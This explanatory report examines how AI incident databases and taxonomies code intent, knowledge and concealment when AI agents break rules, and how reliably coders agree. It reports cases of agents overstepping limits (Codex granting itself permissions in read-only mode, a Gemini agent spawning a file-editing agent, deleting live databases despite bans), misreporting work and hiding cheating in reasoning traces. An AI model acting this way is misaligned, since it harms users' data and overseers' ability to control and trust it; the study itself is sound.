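METR relied heavily on material from AI companies. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead draws on conversations with AI systems that users share on X, often as screenshots or links. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying a user. Mylius had earlier built the classifier that assigns the AIID's MIT codes.

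The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9 and gave 895 posts at least a 5. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents.

A post scores 5 if it includes a transcript or screenshot and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an innocent one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. Most of the incidents therefore count as moderate evidence under the researchers' rubric.

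The scoring prompt instructs a model to rate misalignment and covertness separately, each from none to very high. Covertness closely resembles METR's deception scale. Misalignment is broader than overreach because it includes any single action that departs from what the user asked for, whether or not the agent knew it did. The prompt does not code the agent's knowledge. Instead, it instructs the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

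Two incidents show the range this covers. In one, according to a post, OpenAI's Codex agent noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file anyway. If the post is authentic, this looks very much like a knowing violation. In the other, a user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache and it deleted everything on their drive, apparently because it misunderstood the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the more severe harms in their data are hard to attribute to scheming, because poor comprehension could also explain them.

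The count of 698 is also approximate because it partly reflects how often people retell a story. For example, software had grouped five posts about Replit into one incident, but the researchers split them into five incidents. Going by their descriptions, two of the posts are about the deletion of the live database, two are about a later episode in which Replit wiped a codebase, and one is a round-up. The database deletion also dates from July 2025, before the collection period began. A few errors like this barely affect the total.

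Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Models becoming more disobedient would explain this, but so would wider use of agents or better reporting by users. Nobody knows how many sessions without an incident took place in the same months.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AIID contained only a small fraction of their incidents. The OECD's news-based monitor included the study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), so nearly 700 cases of disobedience and deception count as one incident there.

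### Schemes that code causes, roles or victims

Other schemes for agent incidents leave intent out. The framework for investigators in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) comes closest to coding knowledge. It sorts causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as unclear instructions, and "cognitive errors" by the agent. These errors can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe visible flaws in output or behaviour and don't assume that an agent has human-like mental states.

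This framework can separate the three versions of the hotel case that get identical CSET codes. If the company never mentioned the live database, the cause is contextual, because the task was poorly specified. If the agent mistook the live database for the test copy, it made an error of understanding. If it restated the ban and broke it anyway, the error was in decision-making, which includes giving the wrong goal priority. But the framework has no category for concealment, and "error" is an odd word for a choice the agent planned. It is also a guide for investigations, so it has no counts to compare with METR's.

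Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI systems, runs a registry of agent incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes its 487 records, each of which must quote a public source verbatim. Every record has codes for the agent's autonomy, how the incident started, who acted, and whether a safeguard was present and held (Enkrypt AI, *Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). None of these codes covers intent, knowledge or concealment.

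A vendor of security products has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous, but the registry limits this problem by separating real harm from demonstrations. Of the 487 records, 285 are disclosed security flaws or attacks that researchers demonstrated, and only 5 of those involved harm to a real party. Kumar and colleagues also warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

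The registry's most relevant class for disobedient agents is "safety failure", which covers incidents in which no adversary supplied the trigger. It contains 92 records, 87 of them with real harm. The hotel deletion would belong there, but so would an accidental deletion by an agent that had never received a ban. The code for safeguards might have helped separate the two, but Kumar and colleagues left it out of their statistics because the sources covered it too poorly. Who acted was also debatable in 113 records.

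Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from the AIID and a similar repository, AIAAIC, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure in the interaction between a person and an agent. One is "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what its user understood they had delegated. Wang and colleagues deliberately merged this with cases in which users could not tell what the agent could access. The merged category makes sense for designers who want to give users better controls, but it groups an agent that ignored a clear limit with one whose user never knew the limits.

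The largest collection records the least about the agent. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) coded 9,001 incidents to find out whether companies had warned investors about the risks involved. Their codebook has four labels: the type of risk, who suffered the harm, the responsible actor (the organisation that provided or deployed the system), and whether the harm arose in the system's capabilities, in its interaction with people or in its effects on society. Two language models assigned the labels from the incident records and the articles they cite. An agent can't be recorded as the responsible actor, because that label is for organisations.

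| Scheme | Intent | Knowledge | Concealment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A condition of entry | Part of the overreach score | Separate score | METR's test transcripts, system cards, company reports |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Partly, through misalignment | No separate field | Separate rating | Screenshots and shared conversations |
| Ezell and colleagues | No | Partly, through the type of error | No | Activity logs, system documentation, tool records |
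| Enkrypt AI | No | No | No | Public sources with a verbatim quotation |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | No | No | No | Incident records and the articles they cite |

### What shows that an agent knew?

The schemes that code knowledge or concealment depend on records of what the agent read, wrote and did, and these records vary widely in what they can prove.

A copy of the agent's working text can show that an instruction was available when the agent acted, but not that the instruction had any effect. In Anthropic's re-runs, Mythos 5 often carried on despite a reminder three turns earlier.

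An agent's restatement of a ban before it acts is the best evidence that it registered the ban, and the Codex case has such a restatement. The wording often shows how the agent interpreted the rule. But an agent can still change its mind about whether a rule applies, as Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident, so investigators also need the messages between the restatement and the act.

Sometimes an agent's behaviour shows that it detected a limit, even if it never mentioned one. Several agents in the transcript study got round a block by switching to another method. One Gemini agent in a planning-only mode reportedly started a second agent that had permission to edit files. That step is hard to explain unless the restriction somehow affected what the agent did. This evidence doesn't depend on the agent describing itself honestly, but, as with the Hugging Face break-in, it doesn't show whether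 the agent treated the block as a prohibition.

Many restatements appear in the *reasoning trace*, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. Ezell and colleagues note that this text does not always reflect how the model arrived at its action. They cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on tests before doing it. When researchers penalised models for writing this, the models could learn to hide the misbehaviour. A trace that shows no misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence of innocence, especially if the developer has trained the model on what its traces should look like.

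In 2026, METR reached a more encouraging conclusion. It found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, because their designs don't let them reason at length without writing. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This makes a trace fairly good evidence about a long and difficult plan, such as an escape from a test environment, but less informative about a single delete command, which a model could choose without writing anything first.

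Unfaithful reasoning matters more for motives than for knowledge. An agent that writes "production is off limits" in its trace has registered the ban, as the definition of a knowing violation requires, whatever was happening inside the model. But if it writes "I should hide this from the user", that may not be the reason for its next action. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution with incidents that rest mainly on traces, and they use a prompt to record whether a post contains one. Users may also see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a separate model. If the summary doesn't restate the ban, the summariser may have omitted it.

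Concealment is good evidence of knowledge only if it concerns the forbidden act. An agent that deletes the log entry of its entry into a banned database has probably recognized that someone would object. But agents also misreport their work when they haven't broken any rule. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found what it calls overselling in individual coding sessions, where agents suggested that their work was more complete or better checked than the transcript indicated. Most of the deception in the transcript study was similar, such as claiming to have run tests that never took place.

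An agent's openness about breaking a rule doesn't show that it was unaware of the rule either. It might break a rule knowingly and report this truthfully in its next message, so the violation would involve no deception.

An apology afterwards, like the Replit agent's, is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because the agent can compose it from the user's complaints. Other admissions also give a motive. In the transcript study, one agent said it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative". Investigators can use the logs to check whether it invented the results, but their only evidence for the motive is the agent's own statement.

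### Why press reports rarely contain the best evidence

The AIID relies largely on news coverage, and journalists seldom have an agent's instructions, earlier messages or reasoning. Ezell and colleagues explain that these records can contain private or commercially sensitive information, and that the companies holding them have little incentive to share them. A user can easily post a screenshot of an agent's apology, which makes a good headline, but the project file containing the original ban might run to many pages of confidential code.

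The missing detail limits what researchers can code. Wang and colleagues wanted to record whether agents needed approval for their actions and what they had permission to do, but incident reports rarely covered this consistently, so they coded two broad levels of autonomy instead. Ezell and colleagues had a similar problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to extract confidential data. They could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway.

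More coverage doesn't necessarily help establish what an agent had registered. The AI Incident Database has twelve reports on the Hugging Face break-in and one on incident 1803, in which an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server. Twelve articles could all repeat the same company statement, while one company report with log excerpts could be enough.

The evidence may also be gone before a coder asks for it, because an incident can take weeks or months to reach a database. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some business customers, it stored none of their inputs or outputs.

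The best public evidence therefore comes from developers who choose to publish it, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Few companies disclose incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2%. METR has called for independent investigations of agent misbehaviour to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

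## How reliable are the intent and entity codes?

Missing logs are one reason to doubt an intent code. Another is that two coders can read the same reports and choose different values. Researchers have measured such disagreement in several incident datasets. For the MIT causal taxonomy, every language model in a 2026 pilot beat the human benchmark, but the pilot covered only ten incidents and combined intent, entity and timing in a single score. It is therefore weak evidence about intent and almost no evidence about disobedient agents.

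### Exact match and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is exact match, the share of records on which two coders chose the same value. It can look impressive when one value is so common that the coders could hardly avoid agreeing. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement two coders would reach if they ignored the reports and assigned values at random in their usual proportions.

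The MIT timing field is a good place to see the difference, because the classifier coded 958 of the 988 AIID incidents (97%) as post-deployment. Suppose two people code 100 incidents. Each marks 97 as post-deployment, and they agree on 96:

| | Coder B: post-deployment | Coder B: another value |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: post-deployment** | 95 | 2 |
| **Coder A: another value** | 2 | 1 |

By chance alone, both coders would choose post-deployment 94.09% of the time (0.97 × 0.97) and the other value 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03). Chance agreement is therefore 94.18%, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.31. The low figure is fair because at least one coder chose the other value for five incidents, but both chose it for only one of them.

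If both values had been equally common, the same 96 matches would have produced a kappa of 0.92. The intent codes are much closer to an even split, with 42% of incidents intentional and 57% unintentional, so an exact-match score for intent alone would be far more informative than one for timing.

### How MIT and CSET checked their codes

For the risk literature, a single reviewer assigned each risk's MIT codes and discussed them with colleagues where relevant. Discussion can correct errors and clarify ambiguous passages, but it doesn't produce a second, independent set of codes, so nobody can calculate agreement between reviewers from the repository.

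This is a particular problem for intent, because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, and a source's wording can be ambiguous. An invented example is "Systems may learn to exploit loopholes in their objectives." One reviewer could see a purpose in the word "exploit" and enter "intentional", while another could think the sentence describes a training mistake and enter "unintentional". With only one reviewer per risk, we can't tell how much of the variation in the codes comes from the sources' wording and how much from the reviewers.

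CSET used a stricter procedure for CSETv1, with two independent annotators, peer review and random checks. The AI Incident Database still warns that mistakes happen and asks readers to report them.

The AIID lists individual annotators' work as separate taxonomies. The page for one of them, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, has the same definitions as the page for the first annotator, and neither has an agreement figure for the design-intent field. Someone with both sets of answers could calculate one, but would need to be careful about three things:

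- If annotators corrected their own entries after peer review, the files would overstate how often they had agreed at first.
- Each incident had two annotators but the numbering goes up to at least three, so the pairs probably varied. A low score could come from one unusual annotator.
- If few incidents have a "yes" for design intent, kappa will depend on a handful of cases, as in the timing example.

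Outsiders could also recode a sample from scratch, since CSET's annotation guidelines are public (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024).

The published definitions give some reason to expect annotators to disagree about design intent. For discrimination, CSET tells coders to enter "yes" only on clear evidence, to mark conflicting accounts as unsure, and never to rely on expectation alone. The definition of design intent includes no such standard. If an app makes fake nude images, one annotator might infer the developer's purpose from what the app does, while another might wait for a document or a statement. In the GMF taxonomy, according to Sidhu and colleagues, coders show uncertainty by marking each entry as "known" or "potential". The MIT and CSETv1 definitions of intent include no comparable labels.

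### The June 2026 pilot

Until 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative relied on spot-checks to find and correct errors made by its incident tracker's classifier, and it acknowledged that it had not completed a systematic validation study. In June 2026 it published a small validation study comparing eight language models with human reviewers.

The researchers selected ten incidents from the AIID. They took one from each of the seven MIT risk domains and three more from the most common domains, which are discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports and classified each incident, using the same criteria and instructions as the models. They were not allowed to use outside information or prior knowledge of the incident. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one label for every rating.

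The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, along with GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4. The researchers measured how often each model matched the consensus labels, and used the two reviewers' agreement before discussion as the human baseline.

They used exact match for the causal, domain and subdomain taxonomies, whose values have no natural order. For harm severity and for risk level under the European Union's AI Act, they added a weighted kappa, which penalises a large disagreement more than a near miss. The results with the original instructions were:

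| Taxonomy | Ratings | Models compared with the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (entity, intent and timing) | 30 | All eight comfortably above it |
| Harm severity | 100 | Several met or exceeded it |
| Domain | 10 | Most close to it, one clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Some below it, by about one incident |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Much worse, with four models below chance |

The human reviewers agreed only modestly on the two ordered scales, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity (conventionally "fair") and 0.56 for the EU risk level ("moderate"). A model can therefore match human reliability on harm severity without being very reliable.

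The MIT AI Risk Initiative then tried to improve the weakest result. Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their EU ratings, focusing on those that differed from the consensus, and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. With all five in place, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. But the researchers tested the new wording on the same ten incidents they had used to develop it, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. They plan to set aside human-reviewed incidents to check this.

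Each model also rated the same incidents three times, to measure how often it repeated its rating. This self-consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. Both figures are averages over the five taxonomies, so neither is specific to intent. High self-consistency makes it less likely that a trend in the data comes from random variation between runs. It doesn't make the codes correct, because a model that always judges intent by the developer's goals will be consistent even if that is the wrong test.

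### What the causal score can and can't show

The causal score pools 30 ratings, because each of the ten incidents has codes for entity, intent and timing. Pooling can hide poor agreement on one of these codes. For example, a model that matches the consensus on 24 of the 30 ratings scores 80%, whether it matched on eight incidents for each code or on all ten for timing, nine for entity and only five for intent.

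The pooled score is also easily inflated by chance agreement, because almost every incident is post-deployment. Two coders who assigned values at random, in the proportions of the 988 coded incidents, would match on about 50% of the intent codes, 58% of the entity codes and 94% of the timing codes. Their pooled exact match would be about 67%, or 20 of 30 ratings. The ten pilot incidents were spread across the domains, so their proportions probably differed somewhat, but a score in the 70s would still be much weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. A separate kappa for each field would remove most of this problem.

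The comparison between models and humans is also uneven, because the researchers scored each model against the consensus but scored the reviewers against each other. Matching the consensus is easier. If the reviewers had agreed on 24 of 30 ratings, the human baseline would have been 80%. In the other six cases, the consensus would normally match one reviewer's rating, so each reviewer would agree with it on 27 ratings on average, or 90%. A model with 26 matches (87%) would beat the published baseline but agree with the consensus less often than the average reviewer.

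The MIT AI Risk Repository makes the same comparison, describing the classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts. That can be true even if the classifier is not as good as an expert. Some models may have beaten the causal baseline by enough to still do so in a fairer comparison, but showing this would require scoring the reviewers against the consensus too. Even then, the reviewers would have some advantage because they wrote the consensus. A third expert who took no part in the discussion would be a better benchmark.

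Ten incidents also leave a wide margin of error. If a model matches the consensus on intent in 8 of 10 incidents, the 95% interval for its underlying rate of agreement runs from roughly 49% to 94% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). With 80 matches in 100 incidents, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Pooling the codes into 30 ratings helps less than having 30 independent ratings would, because the three codes for each incident depend on the same reports. A misleading news story could make both the entity and intent codes wrong.

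The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its sample is small. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one. Its caution about sample size applies to every taxonomy, but the pilot also has a weakness specific to disobedient agents.

Only two of the ten incidents came from the system-safety domain, where a coder would most likely put an incident in which an agent broke a rule. In the AIID's published counts, 253 of that domain's 261 incidents are in the subdomain for lack of capability. If the researchers had drawn their two incidents at random from those 261, there would have been a 94% chance that both came from that subdomain. One of them could still have involved an agent that disobeyed, since the Replit deletion has the same subdomain code, but the sampling plan didn't favor such incidents.

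The procedure for revising the instructions also did not test the definition of intent. The researchers rewrote instructions only where the models fell well below the human baseline, and they left those for the causal taxonomy unchanged because it was the easiest for the models. If the models and the reviewers had read unclear wording the same way, the models would have scored well and the wording would not have been revised.

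The pilot may also not fully apply to the codes the AIID currently displays, since these may come from an older model or older instructions.

### Agreement in other incident studies

Other incident studies have published separate agreement figures for each field, which suggest that coders agree more about what harm occurred than about what caused it.

Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5, code the same 10% sample of incidents. Opus had to support every label with a quotation and an explanation. Over three runs, kappa was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk, coded with the 24 MIT subdomains, and 0.73–0.80 for where the harm arose (in the system, its use or society).

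Allmendinger and colleagues' figures for organisations come closest to measuring the reliability of an entity code. Kappa was 0.86–0.92 for who provided the system and 0.66–0.84 for who deployed it. News stories usually name the maker of a product, but identifying the deployer can require a judgement about control. For example, the AIID lists hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside Meta. The study used the EU AI Act's definition instead of the database's labels. But its coders were still choosing between organisations, which is easier than deciding whether an agent or a person was the main cause.

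Opus also reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents, for all labels combined. This is much stronger evidence than the MIT pilot because the sample is ten times larger and kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the labels don't include intent. The comparison between Opus and Sonnet is also less independent than one between two people, since both models come from Anthropic and may code incidents in similar ways.

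*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two team members independently coded each incident, and the researchers measured agreement on a random 150 before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning the mechanism most directly involved in the harm. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

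Coders agreed least at disputed boundaries, including the one between "improper" and "malicious" use. Both involve somebody using a system wrongly, but they differ in whether that person meant harm. If trained coders struggle to judge a person's intent from news reports, they will probably find it at least as hard to judge what an agent expected.

Coders disagree about causes partly because a field often has room for only one of several. Jiao and colleagues describe a school weapons detector that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. They coded the detector's error as the main failure and noted separately that nobody had checked the alert before the police responded. Another coder could reasonably treat the missing check as the main failure. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, found that 82% of documented failures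 of agents in business use involved more than one of four layers: the individual agent, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and large automated fleets. If most agent failures are like this, coders who must name a single entity will often have to choose between two reasonable answers.

| Study | Coders compared | Field | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models | Type of risk | Kappa 0.88–0.90 |
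| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models | Where the harm arose | Kappa 0.73–0.80 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models | Deployer | Kappa 0.66–0.84 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two people | Category of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two people | Failure mode | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two people | Whether serious harm was plausible but unconfirmed | Kappa 0.58 |

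The figures aren't comparable between the two studies, which used different incidents, categories and kinds of coder. In each study, though, coders agreed less on the field closest to a cause than on the type of harm.

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), researchers had a language model read news about 286 incidents and decide which of 171 work tasks had involved AI. The model's kappa against the researchers' consensus was 0.76, lower than their human reference level. Most of its errors were tasks that sounded plausible but belonged to the wrong sector. A model asked about intent could make a similar mistake by supplying a likely motive that the reports never mention. That would help explain why the MIT classifier so rarely coded intent as "other".

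Kumar and colleagues chose not to publish an agreement figure for their agent registry. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the check was not independent. They instead flagged the 113 records in which it was debatable who had acted, and calculated how much those records could affect a result. Among the incidents they coded as the agent's own action, 33% involved real harm. Reassigning the debatable records to make that share as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. This range shows how much the result depends on contested judgements about the entity, which a single kappa would not show.

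### A good average can hide a bad code

Overall agreement can be high even if coders use one value badly. This matters for disobedient agents because few incidents are coded "AI, intentional". A classifier that correctly coded 90% of the 988 incidents would still get about 99 wrong, and all 99 could be among the 127 or more coded "AI, intentional". To know whether that combination is reliable, someone has to check its *precision*, the share of incidents with that code that were coded correctly.

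In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) checked precision separately for each of 20 incident categories. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and its Top 10 ranks security risks in software built on language models. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into the categories. To check the results, a reviewer judged 1,200 incidents from the text alone before seeing the models' votes and making a final decision. Lambros and Wilson also verified 323 of the classifications by hand.

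Precision, the share of incidents given a label that belonged there, ranged from 93% for attacks that slip instructions to a model to 13% for weaknesses in the stores of numerical data that some systems use to look up text. The models did worst on narrow categories that closely resembled another. They also had trouble separating attacks that reveal a system's hidden instructions from attacks that override them, because attackers often reveal the instructions first to prepare for overriding them.

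"AI, intentional" can likewise be hard to separate from two other codes. Deepfake scams could be coded as either "AI, intentional" or "human, intentional", and the Replit deletion was coded as "AI, unintentional". The precision of "AI, intentional" could therefore be much lower than one would expect from the pilot's pooled score.

Lambros and Wilson also tried their categories on 46 incidents involving AI agents, which an OWASP group had collected and labelled independently. The models reproduced only 26% of the labels. This suggests that good results on ordinary incidents may not carry over to agents. But the set is small and the curators may have applied the categories differently, so the result doesn't show that language models are bad at coding agent incidents in general.

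### Agreement on the wrong question

None of these studies tests whether coders can agree on the intent of an agent that knowingly broke a rule. Neither Allmendinger and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues used an intent field. The closest category in Jiao and colleagues' study covers misuse by people, and Lambros and Wilson coded security weaknesses. METR's model grader scores how far an agent overreached, which is a different judgement from the one MIT or CSET coders make.

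Even a high score on such a test would show only that the coders shared an interpretation of the definition, not that the definition supports it. Suppose two reviewers and eight models all code the hotel deletion and take "expected" to mean expected by the company. They would all enter "unintentional", and exact match would be 100%.

Low agreement could be more useful. If half the coders entered "intentional" and half "unintentional", the researchers could see that the definition lacks a rule about whose goal counts, and fix it. In the MIT pilot, the reviewers would have resolved any such split through discussion before the models were scored, and the consensus label would have recorded only the result.

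If a test contained only knowing violations and both coders entered "unintentional" every time, chance agreement would be 100% and kappa would be undefined, because its formula would divide zero by zero. Kappa can only measure how well coders distinguish one kind of case from another, so the test would also need agents that made honest mistakes and agents that had never received the rule.

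## Should a taxonomy record the system's own intent?

Taxonomies differ on whether an intent code should ever apply to an AI system, and better agreement between coders would not settle the question. Some schemes reserve intent for people, while others apply it to the system and judge it by what the system did. A taxonomy could instead stop coding intent for agents and record facts, such as whether anyone had forbidden the act and whether the agent had restated the ban. Recording facts preserves the most information about the hotel case, but press reports rarely contain the necessary evidence.

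### Keeping intent for people

The OECD comes closest to this view in practice. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for incident reports that different countries could share. It mentions intention only where users misuse a system. Its definition allows an AI system to be the "direct cause" of an incident only through a malfunction or an erroneous output. CSETv1's question about design intent also concerns only people.

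One reason for such a rule is responsibility. The hotel's guests can seek compensation from the hotel, and the hotel can seek it from the agent's developer, but nobody can recover money from the agent. If the database entry reads "AI, intentional", the developer can cite it to describe the deletion as the machine's own decision. This argument rests on a prediction about how readers will react, and Perset and colleagues do not make it. The reviewer who objected to calling AI systems "actors" in the MIT taxonomy had a related concern.

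The label "unintentional" can excuse a company just as well. A developer whose agent broke an explicit ban would probably be happy to see the event filed as an accident. An investigator can also describe an agent's conduct without treating it as the whole explanation. In the framework by Ezell and colleagues, an agent's "cognitive errors" are the causes closest to the harm, but they arise from the system's design and the conditions it worked in. An investigator could list the hotel agent's decision to ignore the ban alongside the accessible password and whatever training led the agent to prioritize finishing the task.

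A defender of the rule could reply that most people will see only a chart or a single code, not the investigation. That is a good reason not to combine the machine's conduct and people's purposes in one field, but it isn't a reason against recording them in separate fields.

The other reason is that news reports rarely show how an agent represented its situation, for example whether it had taken the database to be live. But evidence about people's purposes is often limited too. Hoffmann often could not tell whether a developer shared the user's harmful purpose. She reported that uncertainty and still recorded human intent. Investigators can, however, question people and obtain their emails, whereas for an agent they depend on messages from before the act, which may not have been kept.

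Under this rule, the hotel entry would record that nobody wanted the harm, but it would omit the ban and the agent's restatement of it. This also undermines the rule's own aim, because a company that clearly put its live database off limits would get the same entry as one that never mentioned it. The first company is less to blame, so the developer's share of the blame is larger.

### Coding the system's intent from its behaviour

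METR and Shaffer Shane and colleagues judge an agent's intent by its conduct, for example when METR scores how far an agent "knowingly" overreached.

Some legislation also covers deception by the system itself. Under California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, reportable events include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. The clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour, as does METR's catalogue. A developer normally has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, so it may have to decide quickly whether its model's conduct amounted to deception.

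The case for recording the system's own intent is that malfunctions and knowing violations need different remedies. If a taxonomy codes both as "unintentional", nobody can tell from the totals whether knowing violations are becoming more common.

Critics can answer that the same behaviour often fits several descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company looked like deliberate overreach until Anthropic's re-runs indicated that it depended on a mistaken belief about permission. But those re-runs also produced behavioural evidence, so researchers who collect enough of it can distinguish a mistake from a violation. They don't need a theory of machine minds to do this. However, few incidents are re-run, so a coder with a news story about a single run would often have to enter "undetermined".

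In the hotel case, the code depends on which definition of intent coders apply to the system. If they apply the MIT definition to the agent's goal, the deletion is intentional because the agent expected it. It would also be intentional if the company had never mentioned the live database, or if an employee had lifted the ban and ordered the deletion. The code would differ only if the agent had mistaken the live database for the test copy. The field would therefore group obedient agents with disobedient ones, which is the kind of confusion it was meant to remove.

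METR's overreach score avoids this problem, but it also covers unspoken wishes, so the hotel company couldn't tell from the score whether it needed to rewrite its instructions.

### Recording facts instead

A coder could skip intent and use the record to answer five questions: Was an instruction given? Was it in the agent's working text? Did the agent restate it? Did the agent break it? Did the agent conceal the breach?

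Some proposals are similar, although none uses exactly this list. Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a reporting template with a field where reporters are asked to "Describe observable system behaviour" and avoid causal explanations. Reporters also indicate whether dates and numbers of victims are known, estimated or unknown. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep prompts, reasoning traces and actions, along with details of how the agent gained access to each tool. In the hotel case, those details would include the password in the settings file.

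The five questions don't distinguish a deliberate breach from a mistaken one. If the hotel agent mistakes the live database for the test copy, the company has still given the instruction, and the agent has still read it, restated it and broken it. Asking whether the agent concealed the breach doesn't help, because in both cases it reports that the task is complete. A coder also needs to know whether the agent's messages show that it recognised that the instruction covered this command.

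Establishing that fact takes some interpretation, so dropping the word "intent" does not remove judgement from the coding. Using the word "conceal" also requires a judgement about purpose. Coding whether the report disclosed the breach would be easier, since a coder can tell from the text alone.

A more serious objection is that many answers would be "unknown", because public databases seldom have the logs. The Replit deletion suggests that the fields would still be useful. Its published code is "unintentional", but a coder could enter "yes" for whether there was an instruction and whether the agent broke it, and "unknown" for whether the agent had registered the instruction beforehand.

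Companies could make more evidence available by publishing redacted logs with their incident reports, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. To avoid exposing a customer's data, a developer could release only the message in which an agent restated a ban. But the developer would still choose which messages to release.

This approach does not record the agent's aim. The answers would not show that the hotel deletion was a step in the agent's plan rather than damage that the agent foresaw but did not need. They would also poorly summarize Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the PyPI incident, where the model stated a rule and then persuaded itself that the rule didn't apply. Coders would have to explain such cases in the notes.

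### An illustrative set of fields

The six questions below combine a field for human purpose with the facts about the agent. They are an illustration, not a published standard. Each could be answered "yes", "no" or "unknown".

1. Did any person or organisation want the harm?
2. Did an instruction or limit in force forbid what the agent did?
3. Was that instruction or limit available to the agent before it acted?
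4. Did the agent's earlier output or behaviour show that it had registered it?
5. Did the record show that the agent recognised that it applied to this act?
6. Did the agent's report of its work disclose the breach?

An incident with "yes" for questions 2 to 5 is a knowing violation, whether or not the agent disclosed it. For the five versions of the hotel case, the answers would be:

| Version of the case | 1. Harm wanted | 2. Act forbidden | 3. Available | 4. Registered | 5. Recognised as applying | 6. Disclosed |
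|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent restated the ban and broke it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company never mentioned production | No | No | – | – | – | – |
| The agent mistook the live database for the test copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A resentful employee lifted the ban and ordered the deletion | Yes | No | – | – | – | – |
| The agent proposed the command and an employee ran it | No | No | – | – | – | – |

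In the last row, the agent only proposed the command, and the employee ran it on the live database. The answers are the same as for the company that never mentioned production, where the agent performed the act itself, so the entity code has to distinguish the two cases.

Replacing one intent field with these six would give coders five more fields to fill in. The MIT pilot had 16 ratings per incident, including ten for the severity of different harms, so five more would be an increase of about 31%. CSETv1 has 70 criteria by Perset and colleagues' count, so five more would be an increase of about 7%.

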